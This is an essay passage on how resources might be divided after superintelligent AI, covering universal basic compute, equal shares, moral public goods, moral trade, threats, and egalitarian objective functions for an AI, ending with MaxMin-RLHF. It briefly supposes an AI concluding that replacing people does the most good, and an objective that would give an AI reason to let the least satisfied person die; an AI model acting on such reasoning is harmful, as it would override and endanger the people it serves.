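People have also proposed equal shares of AI for the nearer future. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative to a universal basic income. TechSpot reported that he imagined everyone getting a share of the computing power of GPT-7, a future model. People could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

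Sam Altman put a number on the idea in a 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von, which Fortune (2025) also covered. According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, he proposed distributing part of the world's AI capacity equally among all eight billion people. Each person would get a trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write, and could trade, sell or pool them for a project. He preferred this to monthly payments because he wanted people to own something that would grow in value.

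A trillion tokens is about 750 billion English words. Giving that many to every person would take 8 × 10²¹ tokens. If a million tokens cost a dollar, each person's allotment would be worth a million dollars, and the total would be eight quadrillion dollars, dozens of times what the world economy produces in a year. So the proposal only makes sense if AI becomes far more plentiful, and then a trillion tokens would sell for much less. A fixed number of tokens also doesn't guarantee a fixed share of influence. If capacity grows a hundredfold and the allotments stay the same, the part divided equally shrinks to a hundredth of its former share of capacity. Allotting a fixed percentage of capacity would avoid this, but rich people could still buy most of the capacity that isn't divided equally.

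Altman's more recent proposals are vaguer about what people would own. The commentator Nicolle Weeks reported that in 2026 he said he believed in universal basic income less than he used to and favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". According to Fortune (2026), a policy paper OpenAI published in April of that year proposes a nationally managed public wealth fund, with AI companies providing some of the initial money. Weeks objects that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes.

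A stake in a fund pays a person money but, unlike a share of computing power, doesn't let them tell an AI what to do. The fund's managers and the companies' customers decide that. If the money is plentiful, people can spend it on AI, and the difference may not matter much. But if AI is scarce, equal dividends may buy very little of it. A national fund also leaves out people in other countries, whereas the trillion tokens were for everyone.

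OpenAI's business plans are different. At an investment conference in March 2026, Altman predicted that people would buy intelligence on a meter, like water or electricity, according to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*. Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, shows him warning that if computing power is scarce, either the price will rise and rich people will get it, or society will plan its use centrally, which he thinks almost always goes badly. His warning doesn't rule out equal allotments, because if people can trade them, no central planner has to decide what anybody uses them for.

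### Hubinger's four divisions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has asked how humanity should divide its resources after a superintelligence arrives safely. His short answer is to ask the superintelligence, but he thinks the question matters now because what people expect to happen then affects how they behave beforehand. He considers four possible divisions.

Under the first arrangement, people receive resources in proportion to what they already control, including AIs. This is roughly what would happen if AI companies kept their profits. Hubinger thinks it would be a moral catastrophe if the owners used the resources badly. The arrangement would also encourage people to grab control of AIs instead of working to make them safe.

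He also rejects his next option, equal division among everyone now alive. It would make the people alive at the time oligarchs over everyone born later, and might fix their values permanently. It would also give people a reason to spread their ideals and to have as many children as possible who share them. One reader favoured equal division anyway and saw nothing wrong with present people pursuing what they want. The reader argued that those who care about future people can provide for them out of their own shares, and doubted that anyone would have time before superintelligence to gain much by having more children.

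Hubinger's third possibility is that the AI keeps all the resources and uses them to do the most good, without favouring people who already exist. This is close to his ideal, but it gives nobody a reason to behave well beforehand, and present people might not agree to it. A reader pointed out that it could even encourage people to prevent it, since the AI might find that replacing them would do the most good.

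Finally, the AI could reward people in proportion to the good they had done. Hubinger thinks this creates the best incentives, but people who did good in the past may not do good with what they receive. A reader disagreed about the incentives and gave an example. Suppose somebody can choose between a 10% chance of saving the world personally and a 15% chance that somebody else saves it, with everyone dying otherwise. If saving the world earns a huge reward, a selfish person may choose the 10%, and nobody would be left to penalise the gamble if it failed.

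Equal shares avoid this problem. The selfish person receives the same share whoever saves the world, so a 15% chance of receiving it is better for them than a 10% chance. Another reader suggested a compromise, in which everyone starts with one share and loses part of it for endangering the world. Hubinger preferred a mixture of doing the most good and rewarding past good, and regarded equal division as a failure.

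### Equal shares as a focal point

Some supporters of equal division defend it as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. "Everyone alive gets the same" is a very short rule, and it is hard to think of another that so many people would expect others to accept. People would argue about the details of any more complicated rule, and meanwhile each group would have a reason to try to build a superintelligence first and decide the matter alone, which might mean taking less care over safety. These supporters therefore think that choosing among reasonable divisions matters much less than avoiding a fight. They add that outsiders could check a short instruction to an AI more easily than a long one.

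Critics think the people who would have to agree to equal shares have the most to lose. They expect a few company heads and governments to divide the future among themselves according to their bargaining power. Supporters answer that democracies already come surprisingly close to one person, one vote. But according to one critic, governments came to share power largely because they needed educated, productive citizens, and may no longer need them once AI does the work. The critic adds that China has grown rich without becoming a democracy, although many Western politicians expected trade to make it one. Others question whether anyone has shown that a race would end in disaster.

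Whether a powerful person would accept equal shares depends partly on how much they would value owning more. Suppose the head of a leading company has a 50% chance of winning the race, and a 20% chance of losing control of the AI after winning. Racing then offers a 40% chance of owning everything. If either kind of loss would leave them with nothing of value, equal division is better for them when they value one share more than 40% as much as the whole universe. That may well be true of somebody who wants a long and comfortable life for themselves and their family, but not of somebody who wants to decide how everyone lives. People with that ambition are probably more common among those who try to build a superintelligence than among everybody else. Even someone content with an equal share would need to trust the other competitors to stop racing too.

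## Shared goods, trade and spillovers under equal shares

Equal shares settle who controls which resources, but some things people care about can't be divided. If somebody pays to keep tigers alive on Earth, everyone who wants tigers to survive benefits, including people who paid nothing. What one owner does with a share can also affect other people. For example, an owner who raced to settle space could use up resources that others were counting on. And some questions need a single answer for everyone, such as which contracts are valid and what nobody may do even inside their own share.

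Rules that apply to everyone can remove much of the benefit people get from equal shares. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Convergence and Compromise* that a majority could ban things it doesn't care about, even if a minority values them highly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who valued only pleasure might see those laws as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

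### The owners of a million galaxies

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulations of themselves or with consensium, the essay's term for something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Owners value their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and place no value on anyone else's simulations. Twice as much of either good is worth twice as much to them.

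Let a galaxy full of an owner's own simulations be worth 1 to that owner. If everyone builds consensium, each of the million galaxies is worth 1/1,000 to each person, so everyone gets 1,000. But an owner who builds simulations while the rest build consensium gets 999.999 from the others' galaxies and 1 from their own, or 1,000.999 in total. Each owner does slightly better by building simulations, whatever the others do, but if they all build simulations, everyone gets 1 instead of 1,000.

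The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls goods like consensium *moral public goods*. In a 1962 passage that Forethought quotes, the economist Milton Friedman described the problem with them, writing that we might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but not without that assurance.

Forethought's more detailed model has 10 billion people, $100 trillion and three goods, each costing $1 a unit. A person's utility is

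√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and *g* is what everybody together spends on consensium. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches 400. Someone with an equal share of $10,000 therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations. If all 10 billion people act together, each dollar that a person puts into consensium comes with a dollar from everyone else, and is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person. This is twice what a dollar of simulations is worth, so everyone stops buying simulations, cuts basics to $100 and puts $9,900 into consensium.

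| Arrangement | Basics | Simulations | Consensium | Utility of an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 | 260 |
| Equal shares, full coordination | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

A person who kept their $10,000 while everyone else contributed would have a utility of about 755. So equal shares by themselves do no more for consensium than a single owner does. But they let people gain a great deal by coordinating if enough take part. In this model, at least 5 billion people must contribute, because each person values simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium.

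### Getting everyone to pay

Governments solve this problem today by taxing people. Forethought favours the same solution for the future, with power spread widely and taxes funding the goods people vote for. Christiano argues that compulsion is an "active ingredient" when states feed the hungry, so donations cannot simply replace it. But a tax makes some people pay for goods they don't value, and a vote on how to spend it brings back the dangers of majority rule. Forethought acknowledges that people might unite to punish wrongdoers excessively, but doesn't expect this to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. Heretics would still need protection, such as the personal veto over hostile wishes.

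Social pressure can also make people contribute, but probably only in communities of hundreds or thousands, where people know who has paid.

People could fund shared goods without compulsion through assurance contracts, in which each person agrees to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everybody's signature, one refusal ruins it, just as one objection ruins a plan under a general veto. If it requires only 90%, each person has a reason to leave the signing to others. Forethought gives an example with 1,000 people, where $1 of consensium, a shared good, is worth one cent to each person. If 900 people sign, each signer pays $1 and everyone gets $9 of value. But if all 1,000 sign with the same probability, and nobody could gain by changing their own, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

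The contract's success depends on enormous gains. Among 100 million people who value consensium 0.1% as much as their own simulations, it succeeds 99% of the time. At 0.001%, it almost always fails, although each signer would get $900 of value for $1.

A superintelligent AI could make contracts easier to agree on and enforce, but it could also offer new ways to avoid contributing. Someone who expected a deal to provide a shared good could have their own mind altered so that they no longer cared about that good. The organisers would leave them out because they would refuse to contribute. Judged by their original values, they would then benefit without contributing, but if everyone did this, there would be no deal.

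Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that people should treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose, including agents too far away to ever contact. Someone who accepts this wouldn't keep their money and rely on others to pay, because keeping it is evidence that the others keep theirs. But a single ruler could reason the same way, so this would weaken the case for spreading power. The argument also depends on a disputed decision theory.

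All these results depend on what people want. Forethought notes that people rarely give a larger fraction of their income after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. If people spend a fixed fraction on shared goods, neither coordination nor equal shares will increase it. A reader of Christiano's post doubted that donors mainly want to end poverty, since people would then try harder to coordinate. The reader suggested that donors want to be seen as good, even if only by themselves.

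Equal shares can reduce spending on a shared good. Suppose there are 1,000 units, and each person wants one unit for themselves before giving anything to the shared good. A single owner would keep one unit and give 999, while 100 equal owners would keep 100 in total and give 900. The reduction is small if shares are much larger than what people want for themselves, and the 99 people who would otherwise have nothing would probably accept it because each of them gets a unit they want.

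People may also prefer a good that only some of them share. Forethought imagines nationalists who value a unit of benefit to their nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. For every unit each person contributes, cooperating with a billion compatriots is worth 10 million to each nationalist, while cooperating with all 10 billion people is worth only 1 million, so they would fund their nation.

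### How many owners are enough

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many people need to hold power for the future to go nearly as well as possible. It assumes that one moral view is correct and that, on this view, value is proportional to resources. In its simplest model, "bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" want just as much space for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or an untouched cosmos. "Easygoers" are content with a pleasant life in or near the Milky Way. In an auction for space, easygoers bid for the nearby galaxies, and the other two groups divide the rest. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value.

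If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, 100 randomly chosen owners will probably include neither, and the expected value is about 1%. It rises to 9% with 1,000 owners and 43% with 10,000, then levels off at 50% because the group is by then likely to include some bodhisattvas or rivals. Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are, and Forethought's estimates range from one person in four to one in a million. Given this uncertainty, Forethought expects gains to continue until there are between 100,000 and a million owners.

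The outlook in the model is much worse when many owners have rival aims. If one owner in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the bodhisattvas get about 0.1% of the distant resources, and having more than about ten owners hardly helps. The best hope is that the rivals all care a little about some shared good. If each values it at a fraction *m* of their own favourite, a deal requires at least 1/*m* owners. Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one in a million and 1, so more owners make a deal more likely until there are about a million of them.

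Having more owners also makes it more likely that one of them is a "destroyer", who would ruin everything if they could. If one person in a million is a destroyer, the chance of having at least one is 1% with 10,000 owners, 63% with a million, and nearly 100% with eight billion. Forethought thinks a single owner probably couldn't do that much damage, because the others could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system. If a single owner could, adding owners beyond about 10,000 would do more harm than good.

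When all the effects are combined, including the benefit of having people around who disagree with you, the best number of power-holders in the models is between 10,000 and a million. Forethought suspects that the best number is higher, partly because the models leave out fairness. The models' inputs are mostly guesses, and they represent power-holders as no more alike than randomly chosen people, whereas a group that seized power together would probably have similar values.

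These models are a stronger argument against rule by a small group than for equal shares. They measure how much goes to the supposedly correct view. By that measure, a lottery that gave the universe to 100,000 people would do about as well as sharing it among everyone, even though the other eight billion people, who had the same chance of winning, would own nothing.

### Moral trade

People with different values can also help each other without sharing any goal. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, which is trade that is possible because people's moral views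 differ.

Suppose that Victoria and Paul each receive 100 units of resources, and Paul plans to raise animals for meat on his share. He would give up the plan for anything over 2 units, and she would spend up to 10 to stop it. If he drops the plan in return for her spending 6 units on relieving poverty, and he values this as much as having 6 more units himself, both are 4 units better off than without the deal. Equal shares help because either of them can refuse a deal and keep 100 units, a much safer fallback than the random-dictator baseline.

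Even opponents can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to campaign against a gun-control bill and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to campaign for it. They agree to give both sums to Oxfam instead, since their donations would have roughly cancelled out. Owners of equal shares could make a similar trade when they would otherwise spend resources fighting over a common rule.

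Gains from trade are largest when people want different things. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a majority that wants a comfortable utopia in the Milky Way and a minority that wants to fill all the other galaxies with happiness. Both can get almost everything they want. Two people who each want the whole universe can gain much less. Even if they found a use of resources that suited both perfectly, each would only double what they had, because both shares would serve each of them. They might find no such use if they wanted similar but incompatible things, such as the worship of two different gods.

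Ord considers trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, which an AI could probably check, and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. The second is harder, because Paul himself may not know, and contract law doesn't help. People might even start eating meat in the hope that someone would pay them to stop. Ord isn't very worried about this, since people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. People who had no part in a deal may also think it makes the world worse.

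### Threats and unequal bargaining skill

Paul's plan to raise animals wasn't a threat, because he wanted the meat. But suppose he can also build factory farms he has no use for. Each costs him 1 unit, and Victoria minds it as much as losing 10. He threatens to build ten, which would cost him 10 units and be as bad for her as losing her whole share. If she believes him, she is better off giving him 90 units than letting him go ahead. That leaves him with 190 units and her with 10, though they started with 100 each.

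*Convergence and Compromise* contains a similar example and describes threats as a serious danger to any future based on trade. If terrible things take fewer resources to create than equally good things, or matter more, people who carry out their threats could destroy most of the future's value with a small fraction of its resources. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries one out.

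A ban on threats would have to distinguish farms Paul has no use for from farms that raise animals he wants to eat. That again requires knowing what he would have done if Victoria hadn't been willing to pay. The ban would also give anyone who wanted to make threats a reason to start wanting what they threaten to do. Forethought doubts that everybody would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

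Even without threats, one side can get nearly all the benefit of a deal. Victoria and Paul both gain at any price between 2 and 10 units. If Paul's AI bargains better than Victoria's and gets a price of 9.9, he gains 7.9 units and she gains 0.1.

The AI company Anthropic saw this happen on a small scale in *Project Deal* (2026). It gave 69 employees $100 each, and AI agents bought and sold their belongings for them without consulting them during the negotiations. In two of the four versions of the market, each person's agent was randomly assigned to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant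 difference.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with stronger agents rated theirs 4.05. This was a pilot with volunteers from one company, so the exact amounts may not carry over to other markets. But it suggests that designers who divide land or money equally should also give everyone an equally good negotiator, because otherwise people could lose much of their share in deals that seem fair to them.

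### How shares drift apart

Shares would also become unequal without any unfairness. Suppose one person saves everything and earns 2% a year, while another spends all their income. After 100 years the saver has about seven times as much. Such growth can't continue forever if the number of galaxies is fixed, but a patient person can still buy from an impatient one. Forethought expects that people whose wants are easy to satisfy will trade away most of their resources, such as claims to distant galaxies, for something closer to home. These trades would leave a few people owning most of the universe, though nearly everyone might be happy with them.

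Inheritance has a similar effect. If couples in one community always have a single child, who inherits both parents' shares, each person there has eight shares after three generations. If couples in another community have four children and divide their shares among them, each person has an eighth of a share. (What new people should receive from everyone else is a separate question.)

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that this kind of drift is not unjust. He asks readers to imagine starting from a distribution they think just, such as equal shares. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. The fans got what they wanted, and everybody else still has what they had. Nozick argues that if the first distribution was just and people moved from it voluntarily, the second is just too. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick*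 (2023) explains that anyone who objects to the result would have to forbid people from using their resources as they choose. On a larger scale, if eight billion people each gave a thousandth of a share to a composer they loved, the composer would receive eight million shares.

G. A. Cohen replied to Nozick in an essay now published as *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (Cohen, 2009). He argues that people who never bought a ticket keep their own holdings, but what they can do with them depends partly on what others have, and Chamberlain's wealth may give him power over them. The fans may not want him to have that power either. Each might prefer an equal society to a season of basketball but see no point in staying at home unless others do too. The galaxy owners have the same problem, and Cohen's solution is also a tax, which voters could use to limit differences in wealth while still letting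 people pay to see Chamberlain. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) adds that a trade can leave people outside it worse off, which Nozick doesn't address.

How much this matters depends on what a large owner can do to a small one. If everyone keeps enough for a good life and nobody can use their resources against others, the composer's eight million shares do little harm. But a large owner can outbid everyone for scarce things and make bigger threats. Under the rule Roko calls simulated war, the composer could destroy any single person's share using a tiny fraction of their own. If influence over common rules also depended on wealth, people would soon lose the equal influence the division was supposed to give them.

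Designers could prevent drift by dividing everything again from time to time. This works well for computing time, which nobody can save up, so a fresh allotment every year takes nothing away from anyone. It works less well for galaxies, because people would have a reason to use up whatever they were about to lose, and nobody could safely begin a project that would outlast the interval between divisions. Repeated division also requires a permanent authority that can take resources from anyone, whereas the central AI might only have to enforce borders and contracts after a single division. But a society that taxes people to pay for shared goods already has an authority that can take resources, and could use it to tax large holdings and inheritances too.

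## Equal outcomes as the AI's objective

Shares that start equal become unequal unless somebody keeps correcting them. An AI that aims for equal outcomes would make these corrections itself, by giving more to people who had fallen behind. Its designers have to specify what should be equal and how to rank outcomes that are not quite equal.

### What should be equal

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) lists the main things philosophers have proposed making equal, which are welfare (either pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences), resources, and capabilities. Some philosophers think inequality in all of these can be acceptable if citizens have equal political status, which is close to procedural equality.

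If welfare means pleasure or contentment, the main problem is that people adapt to hardship. Suppose a farm worker who has always been poor rates her life at 7 out of 10, and a banker who has just had to sell his yacht rates his at 5. An AI that equalised contentment would take from the worker and give to the banker. Amartya Sen made this objection to measuring well-being by satisfaction.

Equalizing satisfied preferences raises the problem of expensive tastes. In an example Dworkin published in 1981, a man called Louis deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret. Ordinary food now satisfies him less than it satisfies his neighbours, so equal welfare requires giving him more money than them. Dworkin would have Louis pay for the taste himself, but G. A. Cohen replied that people don't choose most of their tastes. In Cohen's example, Paul has the bad luck to love photography,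 which he can't afford, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap.

Luck egalitarians would correct inequalities that come from luck and leave those that come from choice. An AI that followed this rule would need to know how each person acquired their tastes. Binns describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's objection that the rule gives nothing to people who choose to look after a dependant instead of taking a paid job.

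An AI could also equalise satisfaction by changing what people want. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) guards against this by judging possible futures by people's current values. His AI learns a model of each person, which explores a simulated future and scores it between 0 and 1. The AI relearns people's values from time to time, because Hibbard thinks people would hate to be governed by values they had outgrown.

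Equalizing resources avoids the problems of adaptation and expensive tastes, but some people, like Ben with his illness, need more than others to live equally well. Sen proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning what a person is actually able to do or be. For example, a wheelchair user may need more money than a neighbour to be equally able to get to work. This approach requires someone to list the capabilities that matter and decide how much mobility counts against, say, education. Comparing power, meaning how many different goals a person could achieve, requires no such list if every goal counts the same, but it includes a great many goals that nobody has.

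### The objectives and where they differ

Suppose designers have chosen a measure, and call a person's score on it their utility. The simplest objective is to make the sum of the squared differences between people,

(*u*₁ − *u*₂)² + (*u*₁ − *u*₃)² + (*u*₂ − *u*₃)² + …,

as small as possible. Maximin instead maximises the lowest utility, min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ).

Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties in favour of the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three software agents and two items that can't be divided. At least one agent always gets nothing, so the lowest utility is always 0 and maximin can't choose between the allocations. Giving both items to one agent produces utilities of 0, 0 and 17. Leximin instead selects an allocation that gives the items to two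 different agents, with utilities of 0, 5 and 6.

The generalised Gini index puts utilities in order from lowest to highest, *u*₍₁₎ ≤ *u*₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ *u*₍ₙ₎, and maximises

*w*₁*u*₍₁₎ + *w*₂*u*₍₂₎ + … + *w*ₙ*u*₍ₙ₎,

where the weights never increase from one person to the next. Equal weights give the plain total, and putting all the weight on *w*₁ gives maximin. For three people, weights of 5, 3 and 1 give nine times the average utility multiplied by (1 − *G*), where *G* is the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure income inequality.

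The last objective is to maximise *f*(*u*₁) + *f*(*u*₂) + … + *f*(*u*ₙ), where *f* is a concave function, such as the square root, which rises more and more slowly. An extra unit therefore adds more to the sum if it goes to somebody who has less. Hibbard proposes this form for his AI and compares the effect to progressive taxation.

Suppose an AI can choose among six policies for three people.

| Policy | Utilities | Squared differences | Lowest | Gini (5, 3, 1) | Sum of square roots | Total |
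|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 9, 9 | **0** | 9 | 81 | 9 | 27 |
| Q | 16, 16, 64 | 4,608 | **16** | 192 | 16 | 96 |
| R | 16, 25, 36 | 602 | **16** | 191 | 15 | 77 |
| S | 9, 49, 49 | 3,200 | 9 | **241** | 17 | 107 |
| T | 9, 36, 81 | 7,938 | 9 | 234 | **18** | 126 |
| U | 1, 36, 100 | 15,122 | 1 | 213 | 17 | **137** |

The best figure in each column is in bold. Q and R tie under maximin, but leximin selects R because the second worst-off person has 25 under R and 16 under Q. So each rule leads to a different policy, although all except the plain total favour equality in some way.

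Most of these rules are consistent with one test, Lorenz domination. Endriss and colleagues define it by adding up the utilities of the worst-off person, the two worst-off, the three worst-off and so on. One policy dominates another if none of its sums is lower and at least one is higher. Q, R, S and T all dominate P, and no other policy in the table is dominated. A concave sum or a Gini index with positive weights never selects a dominated policy, but the test gives no way to choose among the other five.

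Endriss and colleagues think designers should choose the objective to suit the use. They suggest an egalitarian rule for sharing a satellite that its users paid for together, and maximizing the sum of members' welfare for an online market whose members have no obligations to each other. An AI that acts for everybody seems closer to the satellite, since people can't switch to an alternative.

### Levelling down and the priority view

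An AI that minimised squared differences would choose P, even though everybody is better off under R. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help nobody.

Defenders of equality usually answer that levelling down is better in one respect but much worse overall. An AI could follow this reasoning by maximizing average utility minus *c* times the variance. Moving from P to R raises the average from 9 to about 25.7 and the variance from 0 to about 66.9, so the AI chooses R only if *c* is below about 0.25. If designers multiplied all the utilities by ten, the limit would fall to about 0.025. An AI with a badly chosen *c* could therefore make everyone worse off.

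Maximin doesn't rank P above R, but it ranks 16, 16, 64 and 16, 16, 16 equally, so it permits waste. Leximin, concave sums and Gini indices with positive weights never level down, because raising one person's utility without lowering anyone else's always improves the score.

Parfit described an alternative to valuing equality, the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. How much a benefit matters doesn't depend on how well off other people are. A concave sum expresses this view. If the sum adds square roots, giving 7 more units to somebody with 9 raises it by 1, while giving them to somebody with 36 raises it by only about 0.56.

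The Gini index gives each person a weight that depends on how many others are worse off. Suppose three people have 9, 49 and 49 under policy S, and 9, 36 and 81 under policy T. The index favours S, by 241 to 234. If the person with 9 had 100 instead under both policies, the index would favour T, by 523 to 492, although nothing would have changed for the two people the choice affects. The sum of square roots favours T in both cases. People who care about relative position may accept the reversal, but it means an AI using the index couldn't settle a dispute in one village without knowing how well off everyone else in the world was.

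The priority view can, oddly, lead the AI to refuse a gamble that is better for the only person it acts for. Suppose that person can have either a certain utility of 36 or a coin toss between 0 and 100. The coin toss is better for them because its expected utility is 50. But the AI compares the expected square root of utility, which is 5 for the coin toss and 6 for the certain option, so it refuses the coin toss. Designers can avoid this by taking the square root of each person's expected utility, but then the AI would judge people's prospects and ignore how unequal the results turned out to be.

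### People who are hard to please

Maximin and the plain total require different comparisons between people. Suppose option X gives two people utilities of 4 and 10, and option Y gives them 6 and 7. Maximin selects Y, and the total selects X. Now suppose the AI set the first person's scale 10 points too low. The corrected utilities are 14 and 10 under X, and 16 and 7 under Y. Maximin now selects X, because the AI was wrong about who was worse off, while the total still selects X.

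Maximin depends only on who is worse off, not by how much. If designers replaced everyone's numbers with their logarithms, maximin would still select Y, but maximizing the total would now select Y instead of X. Squared differences, Gini indices and concave sums generally require comparisons of both levels and gains, so they are open to both kinds of error.

Under maximin, a person who is hard to please can end up with most of the resources. Suppose an AI divides 100 units among 100 people. Ninety-nine of them get a utility of 1 from each unit, and the last gets only 0.01 from each. Maximin gives the last person just over 50 units and everyone else about half a unit.

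| Objective | Resources for the hard-to-please person | Resources for each other person | Utility of the hard-to-please person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 0 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Sum of √*u* | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.0001 |
| Sum of log *u* | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sum of −1/*u* | 9.2 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Maximin | 50.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under maximin, everybody else loses half of what they could have had to bring one person up to their level. If that person got only 0.001 from each unit, maximin would give them about 91 units. Maximizing the sum of square roots instead gives that person less than an equal share. Maximizing the sum of logarithms divides resources equally whatever people's tastes, because it gives the same answer as the Nash product with a fallback of 0. Choosing "a concave sum" therefore settles little, because the curve of *f* determines whether the AI neglects people who are hard to please,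 treats them like everyone else or gives them far more.

The reason a person is hard to please matters a great deal. Many people would accept the maximin row for somebody in severe pain but reject it for Louis, with his taste for claret, even though the numbers are the same in both cases. People would also have a reason to appear hard to please, since under maximin anyone who convinced the AI that they got half as much satisfaction from everything would receive twice as much as others.

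Hibbard rejects maximin partly because of people whom nothing can satisfy. If somebody scores every future at 0, the lowest score is always 0 and the AI has no reason to help anybody. If the AI averages the scores instead, that person has no effect on its choices.

Death causes a similar problem. If the AI gives a dead person a score of 0, maximin again makes every policy equally good once somebody is sure to die. If the AI leaves the dead out, it gains a reason to let the least satisfied person die. For example, if the two lowest scores are 0.2 and 0.6, the death of the person at 0.2 raises the minimum to 0.6. Hibbard therefore scores the dead at 0 and uses a concave sum, so a death always counts as a loss and the AI still has reason to help the living.

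Leximin would also solve these two problems, because the AI would move on to the next person whenever it could do nothing for the worst-off. But it wouldn't help when the worst-off person benefits a little from every extra unit. Hibbard also objects that even the most progressive societies help people other than the worst-off, and this political objection applies to both rules.

### What happens to disagreement

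An AI that equalises outcomes doesn't count how many people are on each side, so 99 people who want A get no larger share of the time than one person who wants B. It treats disagreement as information about who would gain or lose, then either overrides the objectors or compensates them.

Suppose everyone in a region wants a dam except one woman, whose valley it would flood. The AI could build the dam and give her a better house elsewhere, until she was as well off as her neighbours. Without a veto, she couldn't refuse. If she objects because she thinks rivers should run free, what the AI owes her depends on what it equalises. If it equalises resources or capabilities, it owes her nothing beyond the house. If it equalises satisfied preferences, it also owes her something for the lost river, though she may regard any payment as a bribe.

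Compensation is worse when the wish is hostile. Suppose a fanatic has a utility of 10 because a heretic lives comfortably at 50, and each unit of utility the heretic loses raises the fanatic's by 1. If the AI has nothing else to offer the fanatic, maximin, least squared difference and the sum of square roots all lead it to harm the heretic by 20 units, so that each has 30. Designers who measure preferences would have to leave such wishes out. Measuring health or resources avoids the problem, because neither depends on a person's wishes about others.

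People can also disagree about the measure. The banker is worse off than the farm worker if the measure is contentment, but better off if it is resources. Any transfer between them reduces one inequality and increases the other, so the instruction to equalise doesn't determine which measure to use. Binns describes the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that different parts of life call for different standards. For example, votes should be equal whatever people's talents, while jobs may go to whoever is best qualified. An AI could follow that view, but people would then disagree about where one part of life ends and another begins. If designers let people vote on the measure, outcome equality would depend on a procedure.

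### Training a language model for its least satisfied group

Several researchers have built or proposed AI systems with objectives of this kind. An early example concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that get high scores from the reward model.

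*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed how a single reward model fails a minority. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

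The method first sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. In tests with two groups, everyone was in the right group after four rounds. The method then finds the group with the lowest expected reward, adjusts the language model to raise that group's expected reward slightly, and checks again which group has the lowest.

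On one dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the majority's preferences and 60% by the minority's. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. So the minority gained a lot and the majority lost nothing. But there were only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, and no real people took part. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can easily be both, so that experiment gives little evidence about groups whose wishes conflict.

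The method also has a problem with interpersonal comparison, because the AI can't work out from people's choices alone which group to help. These reward models predict choices from the gap between two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave every prediction the same, but it could change which group looks worst off.

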